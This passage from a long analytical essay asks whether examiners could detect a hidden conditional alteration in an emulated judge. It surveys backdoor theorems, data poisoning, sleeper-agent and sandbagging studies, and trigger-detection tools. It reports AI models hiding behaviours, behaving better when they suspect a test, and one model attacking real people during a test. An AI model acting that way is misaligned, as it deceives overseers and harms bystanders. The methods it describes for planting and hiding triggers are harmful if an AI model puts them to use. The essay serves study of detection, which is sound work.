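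The same held for more ordinary triggers. When the trigger was a set of up to ten strings of text that all had to be present, the defender typically needed no more than about three times as many examples as the attacker, and the two numbers rose together. For three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns in word choice, the defender's average accuracy was within two points of the attacker's.

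But the defender in these experiments had many inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and the judge's examiners have none. Kaneko notes that even full access to a model's weights doesn't supply representative triggers, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain by keeping them sparse. In practice, defenders find triggers by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or by analysing incidents afterwards. For the text-string triggers, Kaneko got usable labels by searching the altered model with an existing method that works from its parameters, but when the trigger needed all ten strings, most runs failed to reach the target accuracy.

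An examiner who has a set of triggers already knows that the emulation is altered. Kaneko's theorem would help her find out when the alteration takes effect, but it wouldn't help her find the first trigger. The theorem also allows the condition to be a simple password. A fixed phrase is easy to learn from examples, so poisoning can install it, but a long one is still hard to guess.

The theorem does not cover makers who put the rule in by another route, such as writing the parameters directly or tampering with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko classes the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues as a direct modification of the model. An AI that builds emulations would probably fall outside the theorem too, since it sets the parameters that a brain scan leaves open. The theorem would apply only if humans ran the fitting procedure themselves, with their own random numbers,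 and the AI only labeled the data.

### From classifiers to emulations

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their theorem for models that take one input and return one answer. An emulated person takes in continuous sensation, remembers it, and behaves a little differently each time. Extending the theorem to emulated people is an inference, but the reasoning doesn't depend on what the model is for. It requires only a model that behaves as before unless a check succeeds, and a check that nobody without the key can satisfy.

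The check would be easiest to put in the software around the emulated brain, such as the code that turns camera images into optic nerve signals. There it could run with perfect precision, without changing any simulated neuron until the trigger arrived. This would answer the doubt about whether any builder could alter a person that precisely, but anyone reading the code would look there first.

Building the check out of simulated neurons is more speculative. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a standard result that networks of idealised neurons can compute any logical function. Simulated biological neurons are noisier, and a signature check fails if it gets one bit wrong. The builder would also have to add neurons, which would then not match the scan, or use the existing ones without disturbing what they already do. Nobody appears to have tried this, even in a model of a fly.

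Wherever the check is, the builder or an accomplice has to get the secret to the judge, perhaps by planting it in something she is likely to read. This is impossible without some channel to her, but if one exists, the delivery may be hard to notice. The bank's dishonest customers needed only a few digits that nobody paid attention to.

In Srivastava's proof, whoever controls such a channel holds a secret key and uses it to put a trigger into every input the model receives in use. The judge's builder could do this if all her case files passed through a system the builder controlled. The trigger rate is then 100% in use and 2^−n in testing, and no feasible tester can do noticeably better than chance at telling the safe model from the unsafe one. The proof assumes trapdoor functions, which are one-way functions that a secret key makes easy to reverse. It also assumes that the tester cannot run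 the model's hidden function herself, because in Srivastava's design anyone who could run it could make triggers.

A builder might manage without an accomplice if the trigger were something she would encounter in real life but testers couldn't imitate, such as a letter of appointment with the government's genuine digital signature. She would receive the letter on taking office, and the examiners couldn't forge it. This is conjecture, and an obvious remedy is for the government to sign a mock appointment for use in the tests.

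### Conditions that a tester could guess

The judge's own trigger is power that nobody can check. A sensible examiner would think of this condition early, and she would not need a secret key to stage it.

A cleverer tester can find conditions of this kind much faster. Suppose the examiners list 1,000 features that a situation might have, such as that no court can overrule her or that she has recently lost a friend, and suppose the trigger is some combination of five of them. There are about 8 trillion possible combinations. A thousand copies of her, running a thousand times faster than life, would need about 940 years to try them all in one-hour sessions, with one combination per session. But if the examiners can fit 100 randomly chosen features into each session, the chance that a session contains the right five is about 1 in 110,000. In 20 minutes, the same copies could then run about 330,000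 sessions, enough for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger.

These figures are invented, and they make the examiners' search look easier than it would be. Many features exclude each other, the judge may have to believe that the situation is real, and the list may lack the feature that matters. Still, a builder who uses a situation as the trigger is relying on the examiners not to think of it, so an equally intelligent examiner helps a great deal, as Christiano supposed. The fifth step of the argument, that examiners can't find the trigger by choosing better tests, is therefore sound when the trigger is a secret but much weaker when it is a situation. A builder can use a secret to avoid the risk that examiners might guess the trigger, but somebody must then deliver it.

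### If the cryptography fails

As stated, the 2022 theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, and assumptions about what computers can't do have become less secure in 2026.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found in July with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other applies to a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running the code, since it takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme.

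In October, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a faster method with a computer-checked proof. The refutation doesn't break any one-way function in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store. The refutation also doesn't show that one-way functions are impossible in theory, because reversing them only has to take longer than any fixed power of the input's length, and some running times that are less than exponential meet that requirement.

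In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several new encryption standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers judged that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of those standards, vastly more than older attacks need. They also found that other results in the same batch strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Lattices matter here mainly for the theorems about testers who can read the parameters.

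The announcement of December 5 is harder to assess because the findings are secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, but they said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice results, and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Since the companies want everyone to move to those standards faster, the weaknesses are probably in the older public-key systems that the standards will replace. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

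These discoveries do little to weaken the theorem, which works with any one-way function. A builder can use whichever scheme has best survived attack, and refuting the assumption that one-way functions exist would mean breaking every candidate. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that AI attacks will leave people more confident in the problems that survive, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world with one-way functions but no public-key encryption. Signatures would still be possible in Minicrypt, so the 2022 theorem would hold there. Srivastava's proof probably wouldn't, because it uses trapdoor functions, which belong to public-key cryptography.

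A cleverer tester could still find the condition by breaking the particular scheme the builder chose. Her chances depend on whether her tools are better than the builder expected, and the tools may well be worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A tester who relies on commercial models might therefore have access to less cryptographic knowledge than the builder has.

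Even if every one-way function were broken, testers who see only inputs and outputs would gain almost nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor that relies on no cryptographic assumption. The maker picks an n-bit secret at random, and any given input then has a 2^−n chance of being a trigger. The probability of finding a trigger with m questions is at most m/2^n, however much computing power the tester has. A billion billion questions would have about 3 chances in 10^21 of finding a 128-bit secret. In effect the secret is a random password, which no advance in mathematics would help anyone guess. Srivastava's accomplice could use one too, by adding it to every case file. The maker needs cryptography only against testers who have seen the password in use or can read the parameters that contain it.

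## What has happened when AI models were given hidden triggers?

Cryptographers have proved that hidden triggers can exist, but their proofs do not show how much adding one to a working network would disturb its other behavior. The second step of the argument about the judge assumes that a builder could add one without disturbing the rest of her conduct. Researchers have been trying to do this with AI models since at least 2017, and others have tried to find the hidden triggers.

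### From stop signs to sleeper agents

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier and then checks its accuracy on pictures the firm has never seen. They made 90 altered versions of a network that read 99.5% of handwritten digits correctly. Each version misread one digit as another when a single bright pixel appeared in the corner. On images without the pixel, the altered versions' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points above the original's, and some were slightly below it. Every version gave the intended wrong digit more than 99.9% of the time when the pixel was present.

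The next experiment used American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The altered networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. On signs without stickers, their average accuracy was between 87% and 90%, against 90% for an unaltered network, so a customer who looked only at the average would probably have accepted them. Checking each type of sign separately might have exposed the network whose sticker showed a bomb, which recognised only 76% of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88% for the unaltered network.

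Retraining weakened the trigger but did not remove it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of an altered network on clean Swedish signs. It then scored 74.9% on ordinary signs, two points better than an unaltered network retrained the same way. With stickers on the signs, the altered network's score fell to 61.6%, while the unaltered network's fell only to 70.2%.

These classifiers had nothing resembling values. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, came closer to the judge's case. They trained language models to be helpful in ordinary conditions and harmful when a trigger was present. In one version, the trigger was the current year in the model's instructions. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger looks innocent and that the models pass standard safety evaluations.

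Hubinger's team then gave the models standard safety training. They showed them examples of good answers, rewarded answers that people rated highly, and used adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the hidden behaviour could survive all three methods, and that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately. One would expect this if the trainers' provocations resemble the trigger without containing it. Each penalty would then teach the model not to misbehave on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, so its test results would improve while the hidden behaviour remained.

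The company in Bradley and Saad's story adjusted Emma's parameters whenever she chose badly. If examiners adjusted the judge in the same way, they might only narrow the trigger and make the judge perform better on tests.

Some later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activity, that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, but it doesn't rule out other methods that could.

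### How much poisoned data it takes

Gu and Hubinger controlled the whole training process. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked what an outsider who controlled only a tiny part of the training text could do. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. A successful attack made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

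The attack failed with 100 documents but worked reliably with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, which would have made larger models much harder to attack.

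The triggers could also be precise. In a second set of experiments, a model with 6.9 billion parameters switched from English to German after one phrase but almost never did so after a similar-looking one. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Other planted triggers are less specific. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in altered versions of two models with 7 billion parameters, words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers. This helps testers because it raises the trigger rate ε above what the builder intended.

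The poisoning result matters for emulations mostly if the builder is honest, since a dishonest builder can set the parameters directly. Someone who tampered with a few of the brain recordings might get an honest builder to install an alteration unknowingly. But Souly and colleagues studied only text, and nobody knows whether this would work with brain recordings or how many would have to be corrupted.

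### Auditors who do not know what to look for

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded.

The only model in that game had been altered, so no team could raise a false alarm by calling it suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a fairer version that also included harmless models. The altered models hid an ability unless they received a password, and each had to score at least 10 percentage points better on some task with the password than without it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that auditors with access only to inputs and outputs could not identify these models, as the theorems about secret triggers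 would suggest.

Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI as the auditor. They made 56 versions of a model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to admit to it. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, but others are conditional. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each investigation.

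With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, and it relied only on the model's outputs. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did less well. On the versions easiest to audit, they averaged about 47%, compared with 40% for chat. On the hardest, they lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

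Internal access may still be useful, because the auditor often used it badly. One internal tool pushed the models towards honesty, and they admitted to faults they did not have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22%. In other runs, a tool pointed almost directly at the hidden behaviour, but the auditor still asked generic questions.

The model that favours Anthropic's researchers is probably the closest to the judge, since its trigger depends on whom it is dealing with. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this behaviour, and none of the internal tools helped. The auditor succeeded when it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model repeatedly wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training had, and the auditor then tested it with users who gave different employers. The auditor found the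 behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

However, the scoring makes the auditor look more reliable than it may be. Every model had something to find, and there was no penalty for nine wrong guesses out of ten, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms. An examiner who made ten accusations against a faithful judge would need some way to tell that all ten were false.

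### Recovering an unknown trigger

An auditor may be able to get the trigger out of the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose parameters are available. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour. It first gets the model to reproduce text it memorised in training, which may include some of the poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious strings and checks whether each one produces the outputs and attention patterns typical of a trigger. (Attention patterns show which parts of the text a model draws on at each step.)

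*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) that respond to a trigger with a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For a more variable behaviour, writing insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all thirteen.

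The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that a model they had altered themselves had done so. They propose a method that needs neither memorised examples nor the labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender started with.

In one method, the auditor takes a public model, assumes it is clean, and trains it as a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' internal activity differs. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger tend to rank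 highest, even if none of them would activate the hidden behavior.

One suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.01. The Harry Potter model scored up to 0.74. Across eight models with planted backdoors, scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. An AI that knew nothing of the triggers wrote most of the 518 groups of prompts, but the researchers made the task somewhat easier by asking for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers, which they thought any large collection would contain.

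The method did less well on another suspect, whose trigger had two parts. This model gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. It scored 0.32. Its internal activity was about 7 standard deviations from normal under the full trigger and about 4 for near misses, compared with 204 and 4 for the Harry Potter model. The judge's trigger also combines facts about her situation, so the weaker signal may be the better guide to her case.

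### Probes of internal activity

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, with the weights chosen to separate two kinds of case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Given a random triggered input and a random ordinary one, such a probe scores the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when researchers fitted them to general contrasts that did not involve the trigger.

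Such a probe detects the change as it happens, so it would find nothing in tests that never gave the judge unchecked power. It would be more useful once she took office, but its reliability would depend on how often the trigger held. Suppose it flags 99% of the hours in which the trigger holds and 1% of the others. If the trigger holds half the time, 99% of the alarms will be true, but if it holds for one hour in a million, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every true one.

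Even an excellent detector may not identify the mechanism that changes the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. They found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Yet for many of these features, switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. An examiner might similarly find neurons in the judge that fire only when nobody can overrule her. But a faithful judge's brain would also have to represent that fact, so the neurons alone would not show that anyone had altered her.

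| Method | What the auditor uses | Models | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, in Sheshadri and colleagues | Behaviour | 56 altered | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| Varied text to continue, in Sheshadri and colleagues | Behaviour | 56 altered | 58% of runs | Not measured |
| Internal tools, in Sheshadri and colleagues | Internal activity and chat | 14 altered, the easiest group | 47% of runs | Not measured |
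| Scanner from Microsoft | Parameters and internal activity | 41 altered, 13 clean | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Ranking by Haselhorst and colleagues | Internal activity and a clean reference model | 8 with planted backdoors | Top-ten scores of 0.30 to 0.80 | Ranks prompts and gives no verdict on the model |
| Linear probes | Internal activity while the trigger is present | Sleeper-agent models | AUROC above 99% | Depend on the alarm threshold |

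### Models that suspect a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it can behave differently in tests even if nobody planted a trigger, because the absence of a test can serve as one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying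 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties that allow oversight are weakening faster than they had expected.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and a sensible model might then carry on as before. Models seem to consider this more often than they used to. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, though the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests were different. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. These models include Kimi K2.6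 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

Testers learn of these suspicions mainly from models' written reasoning, but models now need to write less in order to reason. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems without any written working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A model that can do this can presumably also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

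Internal activity gives some evidence that models can suspect a test without saying so. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic's investigators read the internal states of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, these readings linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

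*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that measured one such effect. peralice, a forum user, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and tested the line in a single environment, but the line was the only difference between the two conditions.

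It can also matter when a model mistakes real people for simulated ones. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so the belief can't fully explain the attacks and may sometimes be an excuse.

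Testers have started to take the problem into account. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They separately examined how well the models could tell such a simulation from real use. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that appears in every context. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

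For the judge's examiners, this kind of trigger is about as bad as a trigger can be. If the trigger is her confidence that nobody is testing her, then ε is close to 0 in any test she recognises, and δ, the trigger's frequency in use, may be close to 1. The builder needs no secret key and no accomplice to deliver it. Better tests help only if she mistakes them for real use, which is less likely the more perceptive she is.

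Her original trigger, unchecked power, already includes much of this. An examiner can stage it only if the judge believes nobody can stop her.

Suppose the judge suspects a test in a random 96% of sessions, and the alteration takes effect only in the other 4%. The examiners then need 25 times as many sessions, or 75 million instead of 3 million. A thousand copies running a thousand times faster than real time would finish in about three days. But her suspicions are very unlikely to be random, because an emulation that suddenly finds that no one has authority over it has strong reason to suspect a test. If she suspects one in every such scene, the examiners won't expose the alteration however many sessions they run.

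The examiners have one advantage over people who test language models. They can give the judge the same sights and sounds she would have at work, including recordings of real hearings. This should work well for ordinary cases. It would be harder to convincingly simulate her first day of absolute power, because there would be no recordings of an earlier one.

### From language models to a person

Classifiers and language models of many sizes have behaved well on ordinary inputs and very differently when given a trigger. The triggers have ranged from a single pixel to the current year. The safest inference seems to be that an emulation could be made to do the same, since nothing about one obviously makes it an exception. But most of the planted behaviours were small, such as a wrong label, some gibberish or a change of language. Nobody has changed what a whole person cares about while leaving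 her memory, humour and professional judgement as they were, and a change that large might well affect how she behaves even when the trigger is absent.

The detection rates are less likely to carry over. Many of the planted triggers were fixed strings, far simpler than a capable builder could devise. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training like theirs may alter a small and readable part of a model, which would make their models easier to audit than ones whose faults arise more diffusely. A builder that knew the published methods could design around them, although Haselhorst and colleagues found some evidence against this. When they trained a model specifically to evade their method, it couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour. But they tested only one of the many kinds of evasion a builder could try.

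Several of the methods rely on features that an emulation would lack. Microsoft's scanner and the most successful audits got their clues by having a language model recite its training text or write the other speaker's lines. An emulated judge would have no reason to remember how the builder set her parameters, and there is no second, trusted emulation of her to use as the clean reference model. But her examiners could compare her behavior with thirty years of her rulings, the memories of people who knew her, and the brain scan. Language models have no biological original, so their auditors must guess what an unaltered version would have done.

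Awareness of tests would almost certainly carry over to emulations, since people already have it. A faithful emulation of a shrewd judge would suspect a staged appointment at least as readily as a language model does, and would probably be on her best behaviour. If the examiners convinced her that nobody was watching and she then behaved somewhat worse, they still would not know whether the builder had altered her.

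## Would anyone recognise the change if it appeared?

Suppose one session does trigger the alteration. The judge comes to believe that her power is unchecked, and she starts putting off a case that could cut her term short. To recognise the alteration, her examiners would have to know that the original judge would have acted differently, but nobody ever saw the original judge in that position.

### The missing answer

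Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness by how well a model's predictions match a biological reference, and they describe two ways to check it. Modellers can fit the model to part of the recorded brain activity and see whether it predicts the rest. Or they can give the model a body and compare its behaviour with the original's. Both checks need a record of the original. The judge left thirty years of rulings and perhaps some brain recordings, but she never held unchecked power, so there is no record of how she would use it. The examiners can't go back and ask her either, because mapping a brain synapse by synapse destroys it. Even if a gentler scan left her alive, they would have to give her unchecked power to see what she did with it.

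Because of chaos, a single decision would prove little even if the original judge were in the next room, so the examiners have to compare how often each judge makes a given decision. They can rerun the scene with the emulated judge a thousand times from one saved state, and if she postpones the case in 30% of the runs, they know her rate to within about 3 percentage points. But they have no runs of the original, and extra runs of the emulation don't make up for that.

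Uploading itself may also have changed her, as Linssen and Koene warn. A judge who no longer ages might see retirement differently even if no one had tampered with her. Linssen and Koene also discuss people who fake, exaggerate or answer at random, and point out that test designers can look for inconsistent answers. This would catch a careless liar, but the altered judge isn't lying in ordinary sessions, and her answers there would be as consistent as the original's.

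### Ordinary values are conditional too

A value that changes with circumstances wouldn't look unnatural, because ordinary people's behaviour also depends on conditions, often peculiar ones.

Personality psychologists long assumed that a trait such as conscientiousness would show in every situation, so people would rank in roughly the same order from one situation to the next. The correlations they found were low, though not zero. Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that much of this variation is part of a person's character. Each person has a profile of if-then rules, such as "if A, she does X, but if B, she does Y". Two people who are equally aggressive on average may therefore be aggressive in different situations.

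Their main evidence comes from children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp. The researchers first asked children and staff to describe other children, and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The features that stood out were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers then chose five situations to record: another child teasing or threatening the child, an adult warning the child, an adult imposing a time out, another child making a friendly approach, and an adult giving praise. Over six weeks, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours.

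Nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised. To remove such effects, the researchers scored each child against the average for all the children in the same situation. They correlated two profiles of each child, drawn from separate sets of encounters. The correlations averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. They would average zero if behaviour were a fixed trait plus noise.

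Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above the camp average for verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when another child was friendly. This child's two profiles correlated at 0.89. Child 28, whose profiles correlated at 0.49, was most aggressive when another child made a friendly approach and not particularly aggressive after a warning.

An examiner who saw an emulation of Child 28 turn nasty in response to kindness could easily suspect a planted trigger, even though nobody planted one in Child 28. A conditional alteration has the same form as a person's natural rules of behaviour, particularly if its trigger is a social situation. Only a comparison with the original person's rules could show that one of the emulation's rules doesn't belong.

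Average scores would make this comparison even harder. Mischel and Shoda liken them to climate figures, which show that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles but are little use for forecasting the weather. If the judge's examiners encountered the trigger in one of 1,000 sessions and averaged her scores, that session could move the average by at most a thousandth of the scale.

### Comparing the two judges

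Suppose that in ordinary court work, the original and the emulation each put their own position ahead of the law in 5% of the cases where their position and the law conflict. With unchecked power, the emulation does so in 40%. Power itself might have caused some or all of the increase, and it might have changed the original too.

Let N stand for ordinary situations and T for situations with the trigger. If p is the original's probability of putting herself first and q is the emulation's, the effect of the alteration is

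[q(T) − q(N)] − [p(T) − p(N)].

The first bracket is 35 percentage points. If the original would have gone from 5% to 15%, the alteration accounts for 25 of those points. If she would have gone to 40%, there is no alteration, and the emulation is a faithful copy of someone who should never have such power. The examiners can measure every term except p(T). An effect of uploading that appears only once she has power would be a further problem, because the formula would include it in the alteration.

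Examiners could estimate p(T) from other people who have held power. But the researchers subtracted this kind of average from the camp data to find out what was particular to each child. The original's own history might be a better guide. Mischel and Shoda thought the psychological features of a situation could predict behaviour in other settings that share them. The judge may have run a charity alone or had clerks who never dared to contradict her, and the people involved could say how she behaved.

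The camp figures are a reason for caution about how far this can go. After 167 hours of observation, the researchers got a correlation of 0.47 when they compared the same five situations with each other. Some of the shortfall is surely measurement noise, but predicting a sixth situation that nobody has observed ought to be harder.

Examiners may not need p(T) to decide whether to give the emulation the post. If she abuses unchecked power in 40% of conflicts, it seems right to refuse her, whoever is to blame. For jobs in which bad conduct is easy to define, not knowing p(T) therefore matters much less. It matters more if people want to use the emulation as a reference for what humans value, because then they have no separate list of right answers to check her against. The cause also matters for other emulations. If the builder caused the change, everyone else it has uploaded is suspect too.

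A large change would also be easier to recognise than a small one. If the judge began ordering executions for parking offences, her old colleagues would notice without a formula. A modest change is harder to recognise if power often changes people in the same way. The examiners could remove the checks on her one at a time and look for a sudden jump in her behaviour, which would be more suspicious than a gradual drift. But real people can also change suddenly when they reach a breaking point, and a builder who expected this test could make the change gradual.

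### If the trigger never comes

Suppose the judge serves for forty years under courts that can overrule her, then retires without the trigger ever occurring. It is not obvious whether anyone should call her altered.

Philosophers would treat this as a question about dispositions, tendencies things have even when they aren't showing them. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On the simplest account, this is because it would break if somebody did. By that standard, the judge has been altered from her first day, because she would put power before the law if nobody could check her.

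Two well-known counterexamples to the simple account bear on testing. The first, from Mark Johnston, is a fragile glass wrapped in packing material, which wouldn't break if someone dropped it. The packing masks the fragility without removing it. The judge's alteration would be masked in the same way if she behaved well because she suspected a test.

C. B. Martin (1994) imagined a dead wire connected to an "electro-fink", a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if you touched the wire, even though it is dead until then. A builder could do something similar to the judge. Her emulated brain might be a perfect copy, while code outside it is set to rewrite her values once nobody can overrule her. On the simple account, she would already count as altered, even though every neuron is copied correctly.

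David Lewis (1997) proposed that a thing has a disposition only if it has an intrinsic property that it would keep long enough to help cause the response. On this account, the judge's brain lacks the disposition, but the brain and the surrounding code together have it. Examiners should probably apply the word "altered" to the whole running system, since that is what would hold office. Martin's device can also work in reverse. If the outside code restored the original's values whenever it detected a test, the test would remove what the examiners were looking for.

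In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave lives by his permission. If the builder holds a secret phrase that would change the judge's values, then on Pettit's view the judge and everyone who comes before her court are in the builder's power from the start, even if the builder never uses the phrase.

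Pettit's argument works less well if the trigger is unchecked power itself, because then nobody can switch the alteration on at will. It is also awkward for her supporters, because a judge whom nobody can overrule has a master's power over the public whether or not anyone has altered her. The argument therefore counts against giving that power to the original too.

On the opposing view, only actual conduct counts. Thomas Nagel, in his essay *Moral Luck* (1979), imagines a man who leaves Germany on business in 1930 and lives harmlessly in Argentina, but who would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. We don't ordinarily judge him as we would judge the officer. By the same standard, forty years of sound rulings make a good judge. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer similarly object to Pettit that how much a power reduces other people's freedom depends on how likely its holder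 is to use it.

Someone who takes this view might add that nearly everybody would do something terrible in some possible situation, so nearly everybody would fail a standard that covers every possible situation. That is a fair objection to requiring a perfect character, but a weaker one to requiring a faithful copy, which only has to share the original's dispositions, including the bad ones.

If the trigger never came during an emulated mind's career, it seems reasonable to say afterwards that the alteration did no harm. But examiners have to decide beforehand whether to appoint her, and they can't assume that the trigger will never come when the appointment might bring it about. Even if only her conduct matters, they need to know what she is disposed to do to estimate the risk.

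### Could the judge tell?

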